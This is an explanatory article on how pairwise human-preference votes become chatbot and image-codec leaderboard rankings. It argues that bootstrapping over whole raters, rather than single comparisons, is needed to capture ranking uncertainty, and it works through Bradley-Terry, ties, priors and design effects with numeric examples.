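# Bootstrapping over raters to test the stability of human-preference leaderboards

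## How pairwise choices become a ranking, and what a bootstrap adds

A human-preference leaderboard ranks AI systems by the choices people make between pairs of their outputs. A person reads two chatbot answers to the same prompt, or looks at two compressed versions of the same photograph, and picks the better one. A statistical model then turns thousands of these picks into one score per system. The people are called raters, the picks are called comparisons, and the systems are called items.

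The scores depend partly on who happened to vote. Many raters make more than one comparison, and raters differ in taste, care and expertise, so a study with different people could produce a different ranking. Bootstrapping over raters estimates how much the ranking could change. An analyst draws raters at random from the existing data, each with all of their comparisons, refits the ranking, and repeats this many times. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026) applies the method to eight datasets of chatbot answers and compressed images.

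### From votes to strengths

The best-known leaderboard of this kind is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. LMSYS, a research group, launched it in 2023. The group grew out of a collaboration of five universities, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed chatbots, and votes for the first answer, the second, a tie, or "both are bad". The platform chooses the two chatbots and reveals their names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that this keeps a chatbot's reputation from influencing the vote.

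The first step from votes to a ranking is a table of who beat whom. Suppose raters have made 250 comparisons among three items:

| | Wins over A | Wins over B | Wins over C | Total wins | Comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 9 | 69 | 110 | 63% |
| B | 40 | – | 120 | 160 | 240 | 67% |
| C | 1 | 20 | – | 21 | 150 | 14% |

B has the highest win rate, yet A beat B by 60 to 40 and did better than B against C. B's rate is high because B was mostly compared with C, the weakest item. Aczel and colleagues give this as the reason win rates alone cannot produce a ranking when raters have compared some pairs more often than others.

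The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item i has a positive strength λᵢ, and the chance that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ).

The win probabilities depend only on the ratios of the strengths. If A, B and C have strengths of 9, 6 and 1, A beats B with probability 9/(9+6), or 60%, and beats C with probability 9/(9+1), or 90%. B beats C with probability 6/(6+1), or about 86%.

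Analysts use maximum likelihood to find the strengths that make the observed results most probable. At these values, each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A simple iteration finds them, starting with a strength of 1 for every item. Each pass divides the number of comparisons between an item and each opponent by the sum of their current strengths, then adds up the results over all opponents. The item's new strength is its total wins divided by that sum. In the example, the first pass gives 1.25 for A, 1.33 for B and 0.28 for C, which are the win rates doubled, so B is still ahead. The second pass gives 1.53, 1.28 and 0.23, which puts A ahead. Further passes settle on the ratio 9 : 6 : 1. A's expected wins are then 100 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.9 = 69, which matches the table.

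The iteration goes back to a 1929 paper by Zermelo. For the basic model, it reaches the single best solution if one exists. None exists when an item never loses, because that item has no finite strength. The counts above fit the model perfectly because they are invented, but real counts do not, so the strengths fitted to them are a compromise. For example, no set of strengths can represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

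Before adopting this model, Arena spent most of 2023 using online Elo, the chess system that adjusts two players' ratings after each game, so that later games weigh more. In *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a December blog post, LMSYS explained that it switched because most chatbots do not change between votes and the whole history of votes is available at once, so the order of votes need not matter. The research paper on the platform, also titled *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), added a correction for uneven pairing. It divides each vote's contribution to the fit by the probability that the platform would show that pair, so that the scores describe a setting in which all pairs meet equally often. The correction still matters because Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), allows new and leading chatbots to appear more often than others.

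### The rating scale and ties

Leaderboards usually convert strengths to numbers in the range of chess ratings by taking the logarithm to base ten, multiplying by 400 and adding a constant. Arena calls its version of this step "purely cosmetic". If C has a score of 1,000 in the example, B has 1,311 and A has 1,382. A gap of 400 points means that raters prefer the higher-scoring model at odds of ten to one, and A's lead of about 70 points over B means odds of 60 to 40. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models on its text leaderboard, with 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527, and its Gemini 4 Argon followed with 1,520. By the Elo convention, a seven-point lead means that raters would prefer the leader about 51 times in 100.

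The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't account for ties, so in its 2023 post LMSYS counted each tie as half a win and half a loss. If A beats B 50 times, loses 30 times and ties 20 times, the record becomes 60 to 40. Leaving the ties out would raise A's share from 60% to 62.5% and its lead to 89 points, because counting ties pulls the scores closer together. Arena's leaderboard shows the same effect, with a top score of 1526 from 4,273 votes with ties and 1550 from 3,309 votes without them.

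Other models give ties their own probability. The documentation of Scorio, a Python package, describes two. In the Rao-Kupper model, i beats j with probability λᵢ / (λᵢ + κλⱼ), where κ is at least 1, and the probability of a tie is 1 minus the two win probabilities. When κ = 1, the tie probability is zero and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. The Davidson model instead adds a tie term, ν√(λᵢλⱼ), to the Bradley-Terry denominator, which makes ties most likely when λᵢ = λⱼ.

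Arena also estimates influences on votes that are unrelated to answer quality. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena began counting votes in May 2026 from battles that interrupt an ordinary chat with one model. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one used earlier in the chat, so Arena added a term to the fit for each bias.

### What the bootstrap does

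A table of fitted scores doesn't show how much they would change with fresh data. We could measure this directly by repeating the study many times and looking at the spread of the results, but that would be too expensive. The bootstrap, which the statistician Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, instead treats the sample as if it were the population.

The analyst draws a resample, a new dataset of the same size, from the original data, putting each unit back after drawing it. Some units therefore appear more than once and others not at all, whereas drawing without replacement would reproduce the original data. In a resample of the 250 comparisons above, about 37% of the originals are missing. The analyst refits the model to the resample, records the scores and the ranking, and repeats the process a thousand times. The spread of the resulting leaderboards around the original estimate approximates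 the spread of that estimate around the truth.

For the three items, a large-sample formula puts the standard error of A's lead over B at about 35 points, and a bootstrap of single comparisons should closely match it. The lead is 70 points, so the middle 95% of resamples would run from roughly 2 to 139 points, and A would finish ahead of B in about 98% of all resamples. A percentage like this, the fraction of resamples in which an item comes first, is the item's top-1 share, and it is often easier to interpret than an interval in points.

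The bootstrap measures only chance variation in sampling. Chiang and colleagues expect their voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, and every resample of those voters has the same slant. The bootstrap also doesn't test the worst case. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) changed the top chatbot in a dataset of 57,477 Arena votes by deleting five votes chosen for their effect. When they chose votes at random, up to 30 changes barely moved the overall order.

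### How Arena reports uncertainty

Arena has used both bootstraps and formulas for its confidence intervals. In December 2023, LMSYS computed them by bootstrapping the Bradley-Terry fit. Chiang and colleagues then compared a bootstrap with the "sandwich" standard error, a formula that stays valid in large samples even where the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. On a replay of 213,576 votes, the two kinds of interval often looked the same. They chose the sandwich because its intervals were smaller in large samples. The code behind today's leaderboards also uses a formula, and LMArena, as the company was then called, lists this among the changes that made the code more than 30 times faster than its predecessor.

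In the sample output in the documentation for LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rating of 1124.07, a variance of 10.85 and an interval from 1117.61 to 1130.53. The interval is the rating plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, an ordinary 95% interval for one model at a time.

The leaderboard now shows four main figures beside each name: rank, rank spread, score with a plus-or-minus interval, and number of votes (Arena, 2026). The rank, or raw rank, is the item's position by score alone, without ties. Arena defines the rank spread from the intervals. An item's best possible rank is one plus the number of other items whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other items whose upper ends exceed its lower end. Arena treats two items as tied if their rank spreads overlap.

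For example, in a late-2026 Arena table, the fourth-place entry, from Anthropic, scored 1507 ± 6, so its interval ended at 1513. Only two intervals began above that, at 1516 and 1517, both for Google models, so the entry's best possible rank was third. Its worst was tenth. The leader, at 1526 ± 10, had a rank spread of 1 to 3. A rank spread gives the ends of a range but no probabilities, so it doesn't show whether the leader's chance of being the best is 55% or 95%.

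All of this depends on the width of the intervals, which are calculated without regard to who voted. In the formulas of Chiang and colleagues, both the fit and its estimated variance are sums over single votes, with no term for the voter, which amounts to treating the votes as independent draws. Arena states this assumption explicitly in a later technical post, where it describes its samples as "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed). The example in LMArena's documentation loads only three columns (the two items and the winner), so its calculation cannot group votes by rater. In this form, the sandwich formula guards against a wrong model of the win probabilities, but not against similarity among votes cast by the same person.

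Whether this matters depends on how the votes are spread across users. The 2024 dataset held 243,329 conversations from 90,051 users, an average of 2.7 each. Some users voted much more than that. Chiang and colleagues were able to sample 25 normal users who had each cast at least 50 votes. Arena invites people in its *FAQ* to vote as often as they like.

### What should be redrawn?

Suppose that in the three-item example, five raters made the 100 comparisons between A and B, twenty each. Four of them split their votes ten to ten, and the fifth chose A every time. The total is 60 to 40, as before, and an analyst who redraws single comparisons will again find A ahead in about 98% of resamples. But A's whole advantage in these comparisons comes from one person. If the analyst redraws five raters instead, the fifth rater is missing from about a third of the resamples (0.8 to the fifth power is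 0.33), and in those A and B tie in their direct comparisons.

Both calculations are correct, but they correspond to different ways of repeating the study. An analyst can resample the raters, prompts or comparisons in a preference dataset. Each comparison belongs to one rater. On Arena, each prompt does too, because visitors write their own, but in a study of image compression many raters may judge the same photographs. Resampling comparisons simulates a repeat in which each vote arrives separately, as if from a new person. Resampling prompts simulates giving the same people new material, which is a second source of variation besides the raters. Resampling raters simulates recruiting new people from the same population, each with their own habits and number of votes.

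Whether to resample raters depends on the claim. A company that wants to know what its five expert testers prefer has no reason to resample them. But readers take a public leaderboard's order as a statement about people in general, and the voters are only a sample of those people. Aczel and colleagues start from this view. They write that a reliable method should give the same order if someone repeats the study, and they approximate a repeat by resampling raters, each with all their votes. They do this both for an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit and for models that also estimate how reliable each rater is.

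## Redrawing whole raters, step by step

A rater-level bootstrap starts from a table in which each row gives the rater, the two items and the winner. The procedure is short:

1. List the R raters.
2. Draw R names from the list at random, putting each name back before the next draw.
3. Build a new dataset from all the comparisons of the raters whose names came up. A rater who came up twice contributes every comparison twice.
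4. Fit the ranking model to the new dataset, with the same settings as for the original data.
5. Save every item's score and rank.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there are B resamples.

Step 2 has to draw from the list of names rather than the table's rater column, because a rater with 60 comparisons fills 60 rows there and would be drawn six times as often as a rater with 10.

The five raters from the earlier example, where the fifth always chose A over B and the others split evenly, can illustrate one pass. Suppose each also compared A with C twice and B with C 28 times. Every rater preferred B to C in 24 of the 28 comparisons, and C's only win over A came from the fourth rater. If the draws are 5, 2, 5, 1 and 4, the fifth rater counts twice and the third is missing. A now beats B by 70 to 30 instead of 60 to 40, while the other results happen to stay the same. The fitted strengths of A,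 B and C are about 13.5 : 5.9 : 1, and A's lead over B grows from 70 points to 145.

In this example the record between A and B depends only on how often the fifth rater comes up, so a small table covers every possible resample:

| Times the fifth rater comes up | Share of resamples | A's record against B | A's lead, from this record alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.8% | 50–50 | 0 |
| 1 | 41.0% | 60–40 | 70 |
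| 2 | 20.5% | 70–30 | 147 |
| 3 | 5.1% | 80–20 | 241 |
| 4 | 0.6% | 90–10 | 382 |
| 5 | 0.03% | 100–0 | no finite value |

The middle 95% of resamples range from 0 to 241 points. With a hundred raters, there are far too many combinations to list, so analysts draw them at random.

Scores from different resamples are comparable only if every fit uses the same zero point, because the data determine only the ratios of the strengths. *Video2World* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, sets the mean rating to 1,000 in each fit. Its bootstrap follows the steps above but resamples source videos instead of raters. Each of the 2,000 resamples draws 39 videos with replacement and includes a video's human judgments once for each time that video is drawn. *Video2World* notes that it did not resample raters, so its intervals hold for the raters in the study.

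### Weights instead of copies

Nobody has to copy rows. Gotwalt, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Applications of the Fractional-Random-Weight Bootstrap*, point out that drawing with replacement amounts to giving each unit a random whole-number weight, the number of times it came up. For raters, the weights w₁, …, w_R add up to R, and each has a mean of 1 and a variance of (R − 1)/R. In the resample above, the weights are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 2. The fit then looks for the strengths that maximize

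w₁ℓ₁(λ) + w₂ℓ₂(λ) + … + w_Rℓ_R(λ),

where ℓᵣ(λ) is the logarithm of the probability of all rater r's choices, given the strengths λ. A weight of zero removes the rater, and a weight of two has the same effect as a second copy.

The ordinary Bradley-Terry model uses only the counts of who beat whom, so an analyst can make one win table per rater at the start. For each resample, the analyst multiplies each table by that rater's weight and adds up the results. In the largest dataset that Aczel and colleagues use, this means drawing weights for 1,977 raters instead of copying roughly 105,000 comparisons. Each rater's weight must apply to all of that rater's comparisons, because giving each comparison its own weight would produce a comparison-level bootstrap.

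### What stays with the rater

Aczel and colleagues justify their choice by writing that it "preserves each rater's comparison distribution". The phrase refers to each rater individually. Each time a rater is drawn, that person's whole record enters the resample unchanged, including the number of comparisons, the pairs the rater saw, and the answers, along with any tastes and mistakes they reflect.

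Redrawing a rater's whole record also preserves the dependence among that rater's choices. A person who likes long answers will repeatedly favour the same chatbots, and a person who clicks on the left image when unsure will do so throughout a session. The analyst doesn't need to know about these habits or model them.

A rater-level bootstrap redraws whole raters and keeps each rater's comparisons as they are. *Bootstrapping Clustered Data in R using lmeresampler* (2021) describes software that can redraw whole clusters, observations within clusters, or both, and advises choosing the scheme that imitates how the data arose. Redrawing only the clusters is called the "cluster bootstrap", after Field and Welsh (2007), and a rater-level bootstrap is one example. Redrawing the comparisons within each rater as well does harm, because a rater's real answers already contain that person's momentary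 slips, and redrawing them adds the same kind of noise again. *Rank Intraclass Correlation for Clustered Data* (2023) adds that redrawing within clusters can pick the same observation twice. Since an observation always agrees with its copy, members of a cluster then look more alike than they are. This bias is worst in small clusters, and the paper recommends drawing whole clusters only.

### What changes from one resample to the next

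The total number of comparisons can vary widely between resamples. The manual for the *bootstrap* command in Stata, a statistics package, notes that when clusters differ in size, so do the resamples. If four raters made 10 comparisons each and a fifth made 60, the original data hold 100 comparisons. About a third of resamples leave out the fifth rater and hold only 50, while about a quarter include that rater at least twice and hold 150 or more.

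Resamples vary in size, which is realistic on an open platform because a repeat of the study would also attract a different number of heavy users. In a study that stops at a fixed number of votes, the resamples vary more in size than real repeats would. Cutting them back to the original size would not solve this, because it would discard part of some raters' records.

The mix of pairs also changes between resamples. If only one rater compared two particular codecs, that pair is absent from more than a third of the resamples and counts double or more in about a quarter. Items that many raters saw keep a steadier share. The number of raters from each group varies too. One of the image datasets has 50 raters who passed a vision screening and 62 who did not take it, and in ordinary draws from all 112, the number of screened raters will usually fall between 40 and 60. If the study fixed these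 numbers in advance, the analyst can draw 50 from the screened group and 62 from the other. Stata has an option for drawing separately within such groups, which are called strata.

### How often a rater goes missing

The two bootstraps differ most in which raters they leave out. With R raters, the chance that a given rater is never picked in R draws is (1 − 1/R)^R, however many comparisons the rater made. That chance is 33% for five raters and about 37% for a hundred. A typical resample of 112 raters leaves out about 41 of them.

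When the analyst draws single comparisons instead, a rater with m of the N comparisons is left out only if none of the N draws picks any of that rater's comparisons. The chance of this is (1 − m/N)^N, or about e⁻ᵐ when m is a small part of N. For a rater with one comparison it is again 37%, and if everyone voted once, the two procedures would be the same. The chance drops to 5% with three comparisons, about one in 22,000 with ten, and around 2 in 10 million billion with 36. A comparison-level bootstrap therefore almost never tests what the ranking would be without a particular busy rater.

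*WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark of video generators, computes its intervals from 1,000 resamples of single votes. Its 2,696 votes on six models came from only seven annotators, so in effect all seven are present in every resample. Resampling annotators instead would have left each one out of about 34% of resamples. On average the annotators agreed with one another on only 66.9% of comparisons, so the ranking could depend on who is on the panel. The published intervals leave out that uncertainty, and the paper calls the ranking "stable" without having varied the panel. Resampling annotators would have given only rough intervals, though, because seven people is very few to draw from.

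Drawing single comparisons also distorts the records of the raters who remain. Each keeps about 63% of their distinct comparisons, some repeated, so a rater with 36 comparisons would have about 23 distinct ones in a resample. This may not matter much for an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, but a rater-quality model estimates each rater's quality from those answers. Suppose a rater agrees with the overall ranking in 27 of 36 comparisons, or 75%. In 95% of resamples with 36 draws from that rater's answers, the agreement would fall between about 61% and 89%. Drawing whole raters keeps the agreement at 75% every time the rater appears, as long as the ranking doesn't change.

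### Copies of a rater need their own labels

In a typical rater-level resample, about a quarter of the original raters are drawn more than once. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit doesn't use rater identity, so the IDs given to the copies don't affect it. They do affect a model with a parameter for each rater, which treats two copies with the same ID as one person with twice as much data.

The rater-quality model of Aczel and colleagues shows what goes wrong. It assumes that rater r makes an informed choice with probability qᵣ, the rater's quality, and otherwise flips a coin. The quality has a Beta(α, β) prior, which expresses what the analyst expects before seeing the rater's answers. Each pass of the fitting procedure estimates how many of the rater's nᵣ choices were informed and then sets

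qᵣ = (expected informed choices + α − 1) / (nᵣ + α + β − 2).

The study uses α = 10 and β = 2, so the prior adds 9 to the numerator and 10 to the denominator, which pulls the estimate towards 0.9. If a rater has 36 comparisons and the expected number of informed choices is held fixed at 18, two copies with separate labels each get a quality of (18 + 9)/(36 + 10) = 27/46, or 0.59. If the copies share a label, the model treats them as one rater with 72 comparisons and 36 expected informed choices, with a quality of (36 + 9)/(72 + 10) = 45/82, or 0.55. This estimate is lower because the model applies the prior only once, when it should apply it once for each copy.

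The gap widens over further passes because the model counts fewer choices as informed when a rater's estimated quality is lower. Consider a rater who picks the favourite in 24 of 36 pairs, each of which the favourite should win 80% of the time. With the item strengths held fixed, the rater's estimated quality settles at 0.83 if the copies are kept separate and 0.77 if they are merged. For raters with quality above 0.9, merging raises the estimate instead, so it exaggerates the differences between raters.

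Using weights instead of copies can lead to the same mistake. The weight wᵣ must multiply the rater's entire contribution, including the prior on qᵣ. It then cancels out of the formula for qᵣ and affects only how much the rater counts towards the item scores. Applying the weight only to the comparisons gives the same result as merging the copies. The prior on the items belongs to no rater, so it enters each fit once.

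Statisticians know the problem from other fields. Cameron's (2022) lecture slides, *Bootstrap methods*, recommend resampling clusters but urge care when the model has an effect for each cluster. Stata's manual gives an example with 56 matched pairs of infants, where the model compares the two infants within each pair. If a pair is drawn twice under the same label, the model treats it as a group of four. The bootstrap standard error is 17.7 with shared labels and 7.9 with new ones. Both figures are imprecise because they come from only 50 resamples, but the calculation with shared labels is wrong however many resamples one takes. Stata creates new labels only on request. *Bootstrap with panel data*, a help page by Sanchez, a member of Stata's staff, adds that without the cluster options, Stata resamples single observations.

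A related fault arises when software breaks up each participant's records before drawing. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested language models that simulate participants in psychology experiments. For tasks with several rounds, their code put all responses in one list, drew single responses from it, and then grouped the selected responses by participant. This breaks the link between one participant's answers, even though the output is grouped by participant. They acknowledge that this is not a participant-level bootstrap and that its standard errors do not preserve the dependence within participants. In preference data, counting each rater's comparisons catches this kind of error. In a correct resample, a rater who made 36 comparisons has 0, 36, 72 or another multiple of 36.

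### Items that vanish or never lose

Leaving out whole raters can also leave the ranking model without a solution. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) states the condition for a solution in the Bradley-Terry model: however one divides the items into two groups, some item in the first must have beaten some item in the second. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) traces this condition to a 1957 paper by Ford and confirms that it is necessary and sufficient for a unique fit. The condition fails if any item was never compared, never lost or never won. In the example, it fails when the fifth rater fills all five places, because A then has no losses. This has a one in 3,125 chance of happening, so about three of 10,000 resamples would have no finite solution.

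The risk depends on how many raters recorded an item's losses. If all the losses come from k raters, the item is unbeaten in roughly e⁻ᵏ of the resamples. For three raters out of 112, this is 4.8%, or nearly 500 resamples in 10,000, even if those three raters account for dozens of losses. The same calculation gives the chance that an item is missing from a resample when only k raters saw it. New leaderboard entries and very strong or weak ones are the most likely to cause these problems.

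The R package described in *Modelling rankings in R* (2018) stops with an error if the user requests plain maximum likelihood on such data, and has an option to add artificial rankings that connect all the items. A program that just runs a fixed number of iterations may return a large, arbitrary score without warning.

Dropping the failed resamples biases the result, because an item that never loses should count as first. Suppose an item is unbeaten in 500 of 10,000 resamples and comes first in 6,000 of the others. Its top-1 share is 65%, but dropping the 500 lowers it to 63%. An analyst should at least report how many fits failed, as Stata does with incomplete replications.

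The usual remedy is a small penalty or a prior that keeps every score finite. *AmbiHTMLBench* (2026), which ranks document-parsing systems, subtracts 0.0005 times the sum of the squared log-strengths from the quantity it maximizes, both in the original fit and in all 2,000 resamples. Arena describes a penalty of similar form for an extended version of its model. Yan's *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) develops a penalized fit for these cases. In its numerical studies, the ranking hardly depended on the size of the penalty.

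If an item wins all ten of its comparisons with an opponent whose strength is held at an average value, the penalty in *AmbiHTMLBench* gives it a lead of about 1,250 points. Aczel and colleagues instead give each strength a Gamma prior with shape 5 and rate 0.1, which produces a lead of about 110 points. Both methods put the item ahead, but the upper end of its interval depends more on the analyst's choice of penalty or prior than on the raters. An item with no comparisons has a strength of (5 − 1)/0.1 = 40 under the Gamma prior, so its rank in that resample depends on where 40 falls among the other strengths. It seems better to leave that rank blank and report how often this occurred.

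A strong prior can also change how stable the ranking appears. When Aczel and colleagues raised the prior's shape parameter from 5 to 100 in an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to 28 image codecs, the share of resamples that ranked the expected winner first rose from 77% to 99.5%, while agreement on the full order fell slightly. The raters were the same in both cases, so anyone who reports a top-1 share should also state the prior.

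Gotwalt and colleagues avoid most failed fits by using positive fractional weights instead of whole-number ones. They draw a random number for each unit (here, a rater) from an exponential distribution with a mean of one, then rescale the numbers to add up to the number of units. No weight is ever zero, so every rater stays in every resample, and an item can be missing or unbeaten only if it already was in the full data. They recommend the method for logistic regressions with few successes, among other cases, and the Bradley-Terry model is a logistic regression. In large samples, fractional weights give the same spread as ordinary resampling. The weights don't fully replace a penalty, because all the raters behind an item's losses can still receive weights close to zero, which makes the item's score very large.

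### Earlier use in image-quality research

Image-quality researchers were redrawing raters well before chatbot leaderboards existed. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017) describes the procedure and provides code for it. The software takes one win table per observer, draws observers with replacement, and refits the scores. It then uses the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each score as a 95% interval. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk say that more than 500 resamples is usual.

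They use Thurstone's model instead of Bradley-Terry. It assumes that judgments of an image's quality are normally distributed around a true value, and that an observer picks whichever image they judge to be better. The two models give similar results. A difference of one unit on their scale means that 75% of observers prefer the higher-scoring image, which corresponds to about 190 points on a chess-style rating scale.

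Their software fixes the first item's score at zero, so that item has no interval, and the intervals of the others tend to widen with distance from it. They therefore warn against judging the difference between two items from their separate intervals. In one of their examples, two scores have variances of 0.431 and 0.683 and a covariance of 0.486, so they tend to rise and fall together. The variance of the difference is 0.431 + 0.683 − 2 × 0.486 = 0.142, whereas ignoring the covariance would give 1.114. An analyst can make this calculation only by saving all the scores from each resample together.

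Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk also studied unanimous answers, which are common when there are few observers. In 1,000 simulated experiments, ordinary maximum likelihood overstated the distances between items, because nothing limits the estimated distance between two items when every observer prefers the same one. Deleting the unanimous pairs made the distances too small. They reduced the bias by adding a prior that favours moderate distances.

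To check the bootstrap, they simulated an experiment with five items with true scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. For each number of observers, they used 10,000 simulated runs to find how wide the intervals should be. They then ran the bootstrap on 50 more experiments with each number of observers. On average, its intervals were almost exactly the right width, but intervals from a single experiment could be too wide or too narrow, especially with few observers.

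This is good evidence that the procedure works as intended, but the test was easy. All the simulated observers had the same true scores and the same amount of random noise, so they had no individual preferences. One observer's answers were therefore no more alike than answers from different observers, and redrawing single answers should have given intervals of about the same width. The simulation doesn't show how accurate the intervals are when observers differ, which is when whole observers need to be redrawn.

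## How much uncertainty is lost when comparisons are redrawn one by one

In a hypothetical example, ten raters each compare items A and B ten times, on different prompts. Six raters choose A every time and four choose B every time, so A wins 60 of the 100 comparisons.

Redrawing single comparisons takes 100 draws, each with a 0.6 probability of being a win for A, so the standard error of A's win rate is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 0.049. Redrawing raters takes only ten draws, each of which adds ten wins or ten losses, so the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or 0.155.

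| | Redrawing comparisons | Redrawing raters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of A's share | 0.049 | 0.155 |
| Middle 95% of resamples | 50% to 69% | 30% to 90% |
| Resamples with A ahead | 97.3% | 63.3% |
| Resamples with a tie | 1.0% | 20.1% |
| Resamples with B ahead | 1.7% | 16.6% |

If ten raters each compare models A and B ten times, and six always choose A while four always choose B, the data contain 100 comparisons but only ten independent opinions. A six-to-four split among ten people is weak evidence that most raters prefer A. Redrawing the comparisons one by one treats all 100 as independent, which makes A look almost certain to be the winner.

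Now suppose the raters do not differ, and each chooses A with 60% probability every time. Some will still choose A eight times and others four, by luck. Redrawing raters then gives a standard error of about 0.045 on average, close to the 0.049 from redrawing comparisons. The first is slightly smaller because, when R raters make equal numbers of comparisons, the bootstrap variance averages only 1 − 1/R times the true variance, or 0.9 times here. In any one dataset the two methods can disagree more, because ten raters give only a rough idea of how much raters vary. The rater-level standard error would fall between about 0.025 and 0.068 in 95% of such datasets.

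### The duplication coefficient

Owen (2007), in *The Pigeonhole Bootstrap*, worked out how much uncertainty a bootstrap misses when it resamples single observations and the same people appear many times. He modeled customers' movie ratings with an effect for each customer and each movie. The customer effects alone are enough for the present question.

Record each comparison as 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins. Every outcome is then the sum of an overall average, a personal deviation for the rater, and an error that is new each time. Call the variance of the deviations σ²ᵣₐₜₑᵣ and the variance of the errors σ²ₑᵣᵣₒᵣ. Rater r makes nᵣ of the N comparisons, so that person's deviation enters the total nᵣ times and adds nᵣ²σ²ᵣₐₜₑᵣ/N² to the variance of A's share. The errors are separate, and together they add σ²ₑᵣᵣₒᵣ/N. Summing over all raters gives

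true variance = (ν σ²ᵣₐₜₑᵣ + σ²ₑᵣᵣₒᵣ) / N, where ν = (n₁² + n₂² + … + n_R²) / N.

A comparison-level bootstrap treats the N outcomes as independent, so it divides their total variance by N. On average this yields about

(σ²ᵣₐₜₑᵣ + σ²ₑᵣᵣₒᵣ) / N.

Redrawing comparisons one by one gets the error part of the variance right, but it counts the rater part once instead of ν times. The exact rater term is slightly smaller than that, by a factor of 1 − ν/N. In the ten-rater example there is no error part and ν is 10, so the two standard errors differ by a factor of √10. Owen and Eckles (2012), in *Bootstrapping Data Arrays of Arbitrary Order*, proved that giving each observation its own random weight has the same defect.

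The duplication coefficient ν is the average number of comparisons made by the rater of a randomly chosen comparison. It equals 1 when each rater made only one comparison and N when one rater made all N comparisons.

Uneven participation raises ν above the average load because busy raters make more of the comparisons. If four raters make 10 comparisons each and a fifth makes 60, the average load is 20, but ν is (4 × 100 + 3,600)/100, or 40. Owen's much larger example is the Netflix dataset, which has 100,480,507 ratings from 480,189 customers, or about 209 each. Individual customers gave from 1 to 17,653 ratings, and ν is about 646. For a quantity that depends mainly on differences between customers, a bootstrap of single ratings would give a standard error about 25 times too small. Dividing N by ν gives the number of equally busy raters who would produce the same rater variance. For Netflix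 this is about 156,000, a third of the actual number of customers.

When all raters make the same number of comparisons, m, ν is equal to m. The true variance is then larger than the comparison-level estimate by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ = σ²ᵣₐₜₑᵣ / (σ²ᵣₐₜₑᵣ + σ²ₑᵣᵣₒᵣ).

Here ρ is the correlation between two outcomes from the same rater. With 40 comparisons per rater and a ρ of 0.05, the true variance is 2.95 times the estimate, so the true standard error is 1.7 times the estimate. A nominal 95% interval would then contain the true value only about 75% of the time.

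Mild differences in taste can produce a correlation of 0.05. If A and B are evenly matched overall, this correlation means that raters' individual probabilities of choosing A have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so roughly two-thirds of them lie between 39% and 61%. A leaning of this size would be hard to distinguish from chance in a single rater's 40 answers.

Even smaller correlations matter when the groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies the factor above, known as the design effect, to MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. With an average of 859 questions per subject, a correlation of 0.001 would raise the variance by 86%. The correction made the verdicts on the top ten models stricter, mainly because of three pairs of adjacent models.

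The formula also implies that collecting more comparisons from the same people reduces the variance only up to a point. When each rater judges the same number of comparisons, the true variance is σ²ᵣₐₜₑᵣ/R + σ²ₑᵣᵣₒᵣ/N, and only the second term shrinks as N grows. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) found an extreme case in a multilingual benchmark of emotional writing, where three annotators judged every item. Differences between annotators made up 29.1% of the variance from random factors, and no number of additional sentences would have raised reliability to the usual threshold of 0.8. Leaving out one annotator changed the top-ranked system in two of the three possible cases. However, part of the 29.1% comes from differences in how lenient the annotators were overall, which would have canceled out if they had chosen between two outputs instead.

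### From one pair to a whole ranking

With only two items, a rater's taste affects every comparison they make. A leaderboard spreads each rater's comparisons over many items, so someone who dislikes a particular image codec can affect its score only in the comparisons that include it. A rater's total number of comparisons therefore overstates how much uncertainty is lost when comparisons are redrawn one by one.

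A better measure is the number of times a typical rater sees a given item. Since each comparison shows two items, this is twice the number of comparisons per rater, divided by the number of items. If the pairs are random, some raters see the item more often than others by chance, which makes ν larger than the average number of exposures, e. For one item, ν is then roughly e + 1, and the design effect is about 1 + eρ. In the image dataset IHQ-all, for instance, raters saw each codec 2.6 times on average. The study chose pairs uniformly at random, so ν for the comparisons involving one codec should be about 3.5, even if every rater had made the same number of comparisons.

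The table applies this to the datasets that Aczel and colleagues used. HUMAINE and MT-Bench contain chatbot answers, and the others contain compressed images. The last column assumes that pairs are chosen at random, that each rater makes the same number of comparisons, and that two comparisons by the same rater have a correlation of 0.05 if they share an item.

| Dataset | Comparisons per rater | Items | Exposures per rater and item | True standard error ÷ comparison-level estimate, if ρ = 0.05 |
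|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHQ-all | 36.4 | 28 | 2.6 | 1.06 |
| HUMAINE | 53.2 | 27 | 3.9 | 1.09 |
| ConHa | 38.3 | 8 | 9.6 | 1.22 |
| MT-Bench | 51.6 | 6 | 17 | 1.36 |
| HiFiC | 261.0 | 9 | 58 | 1.97 |
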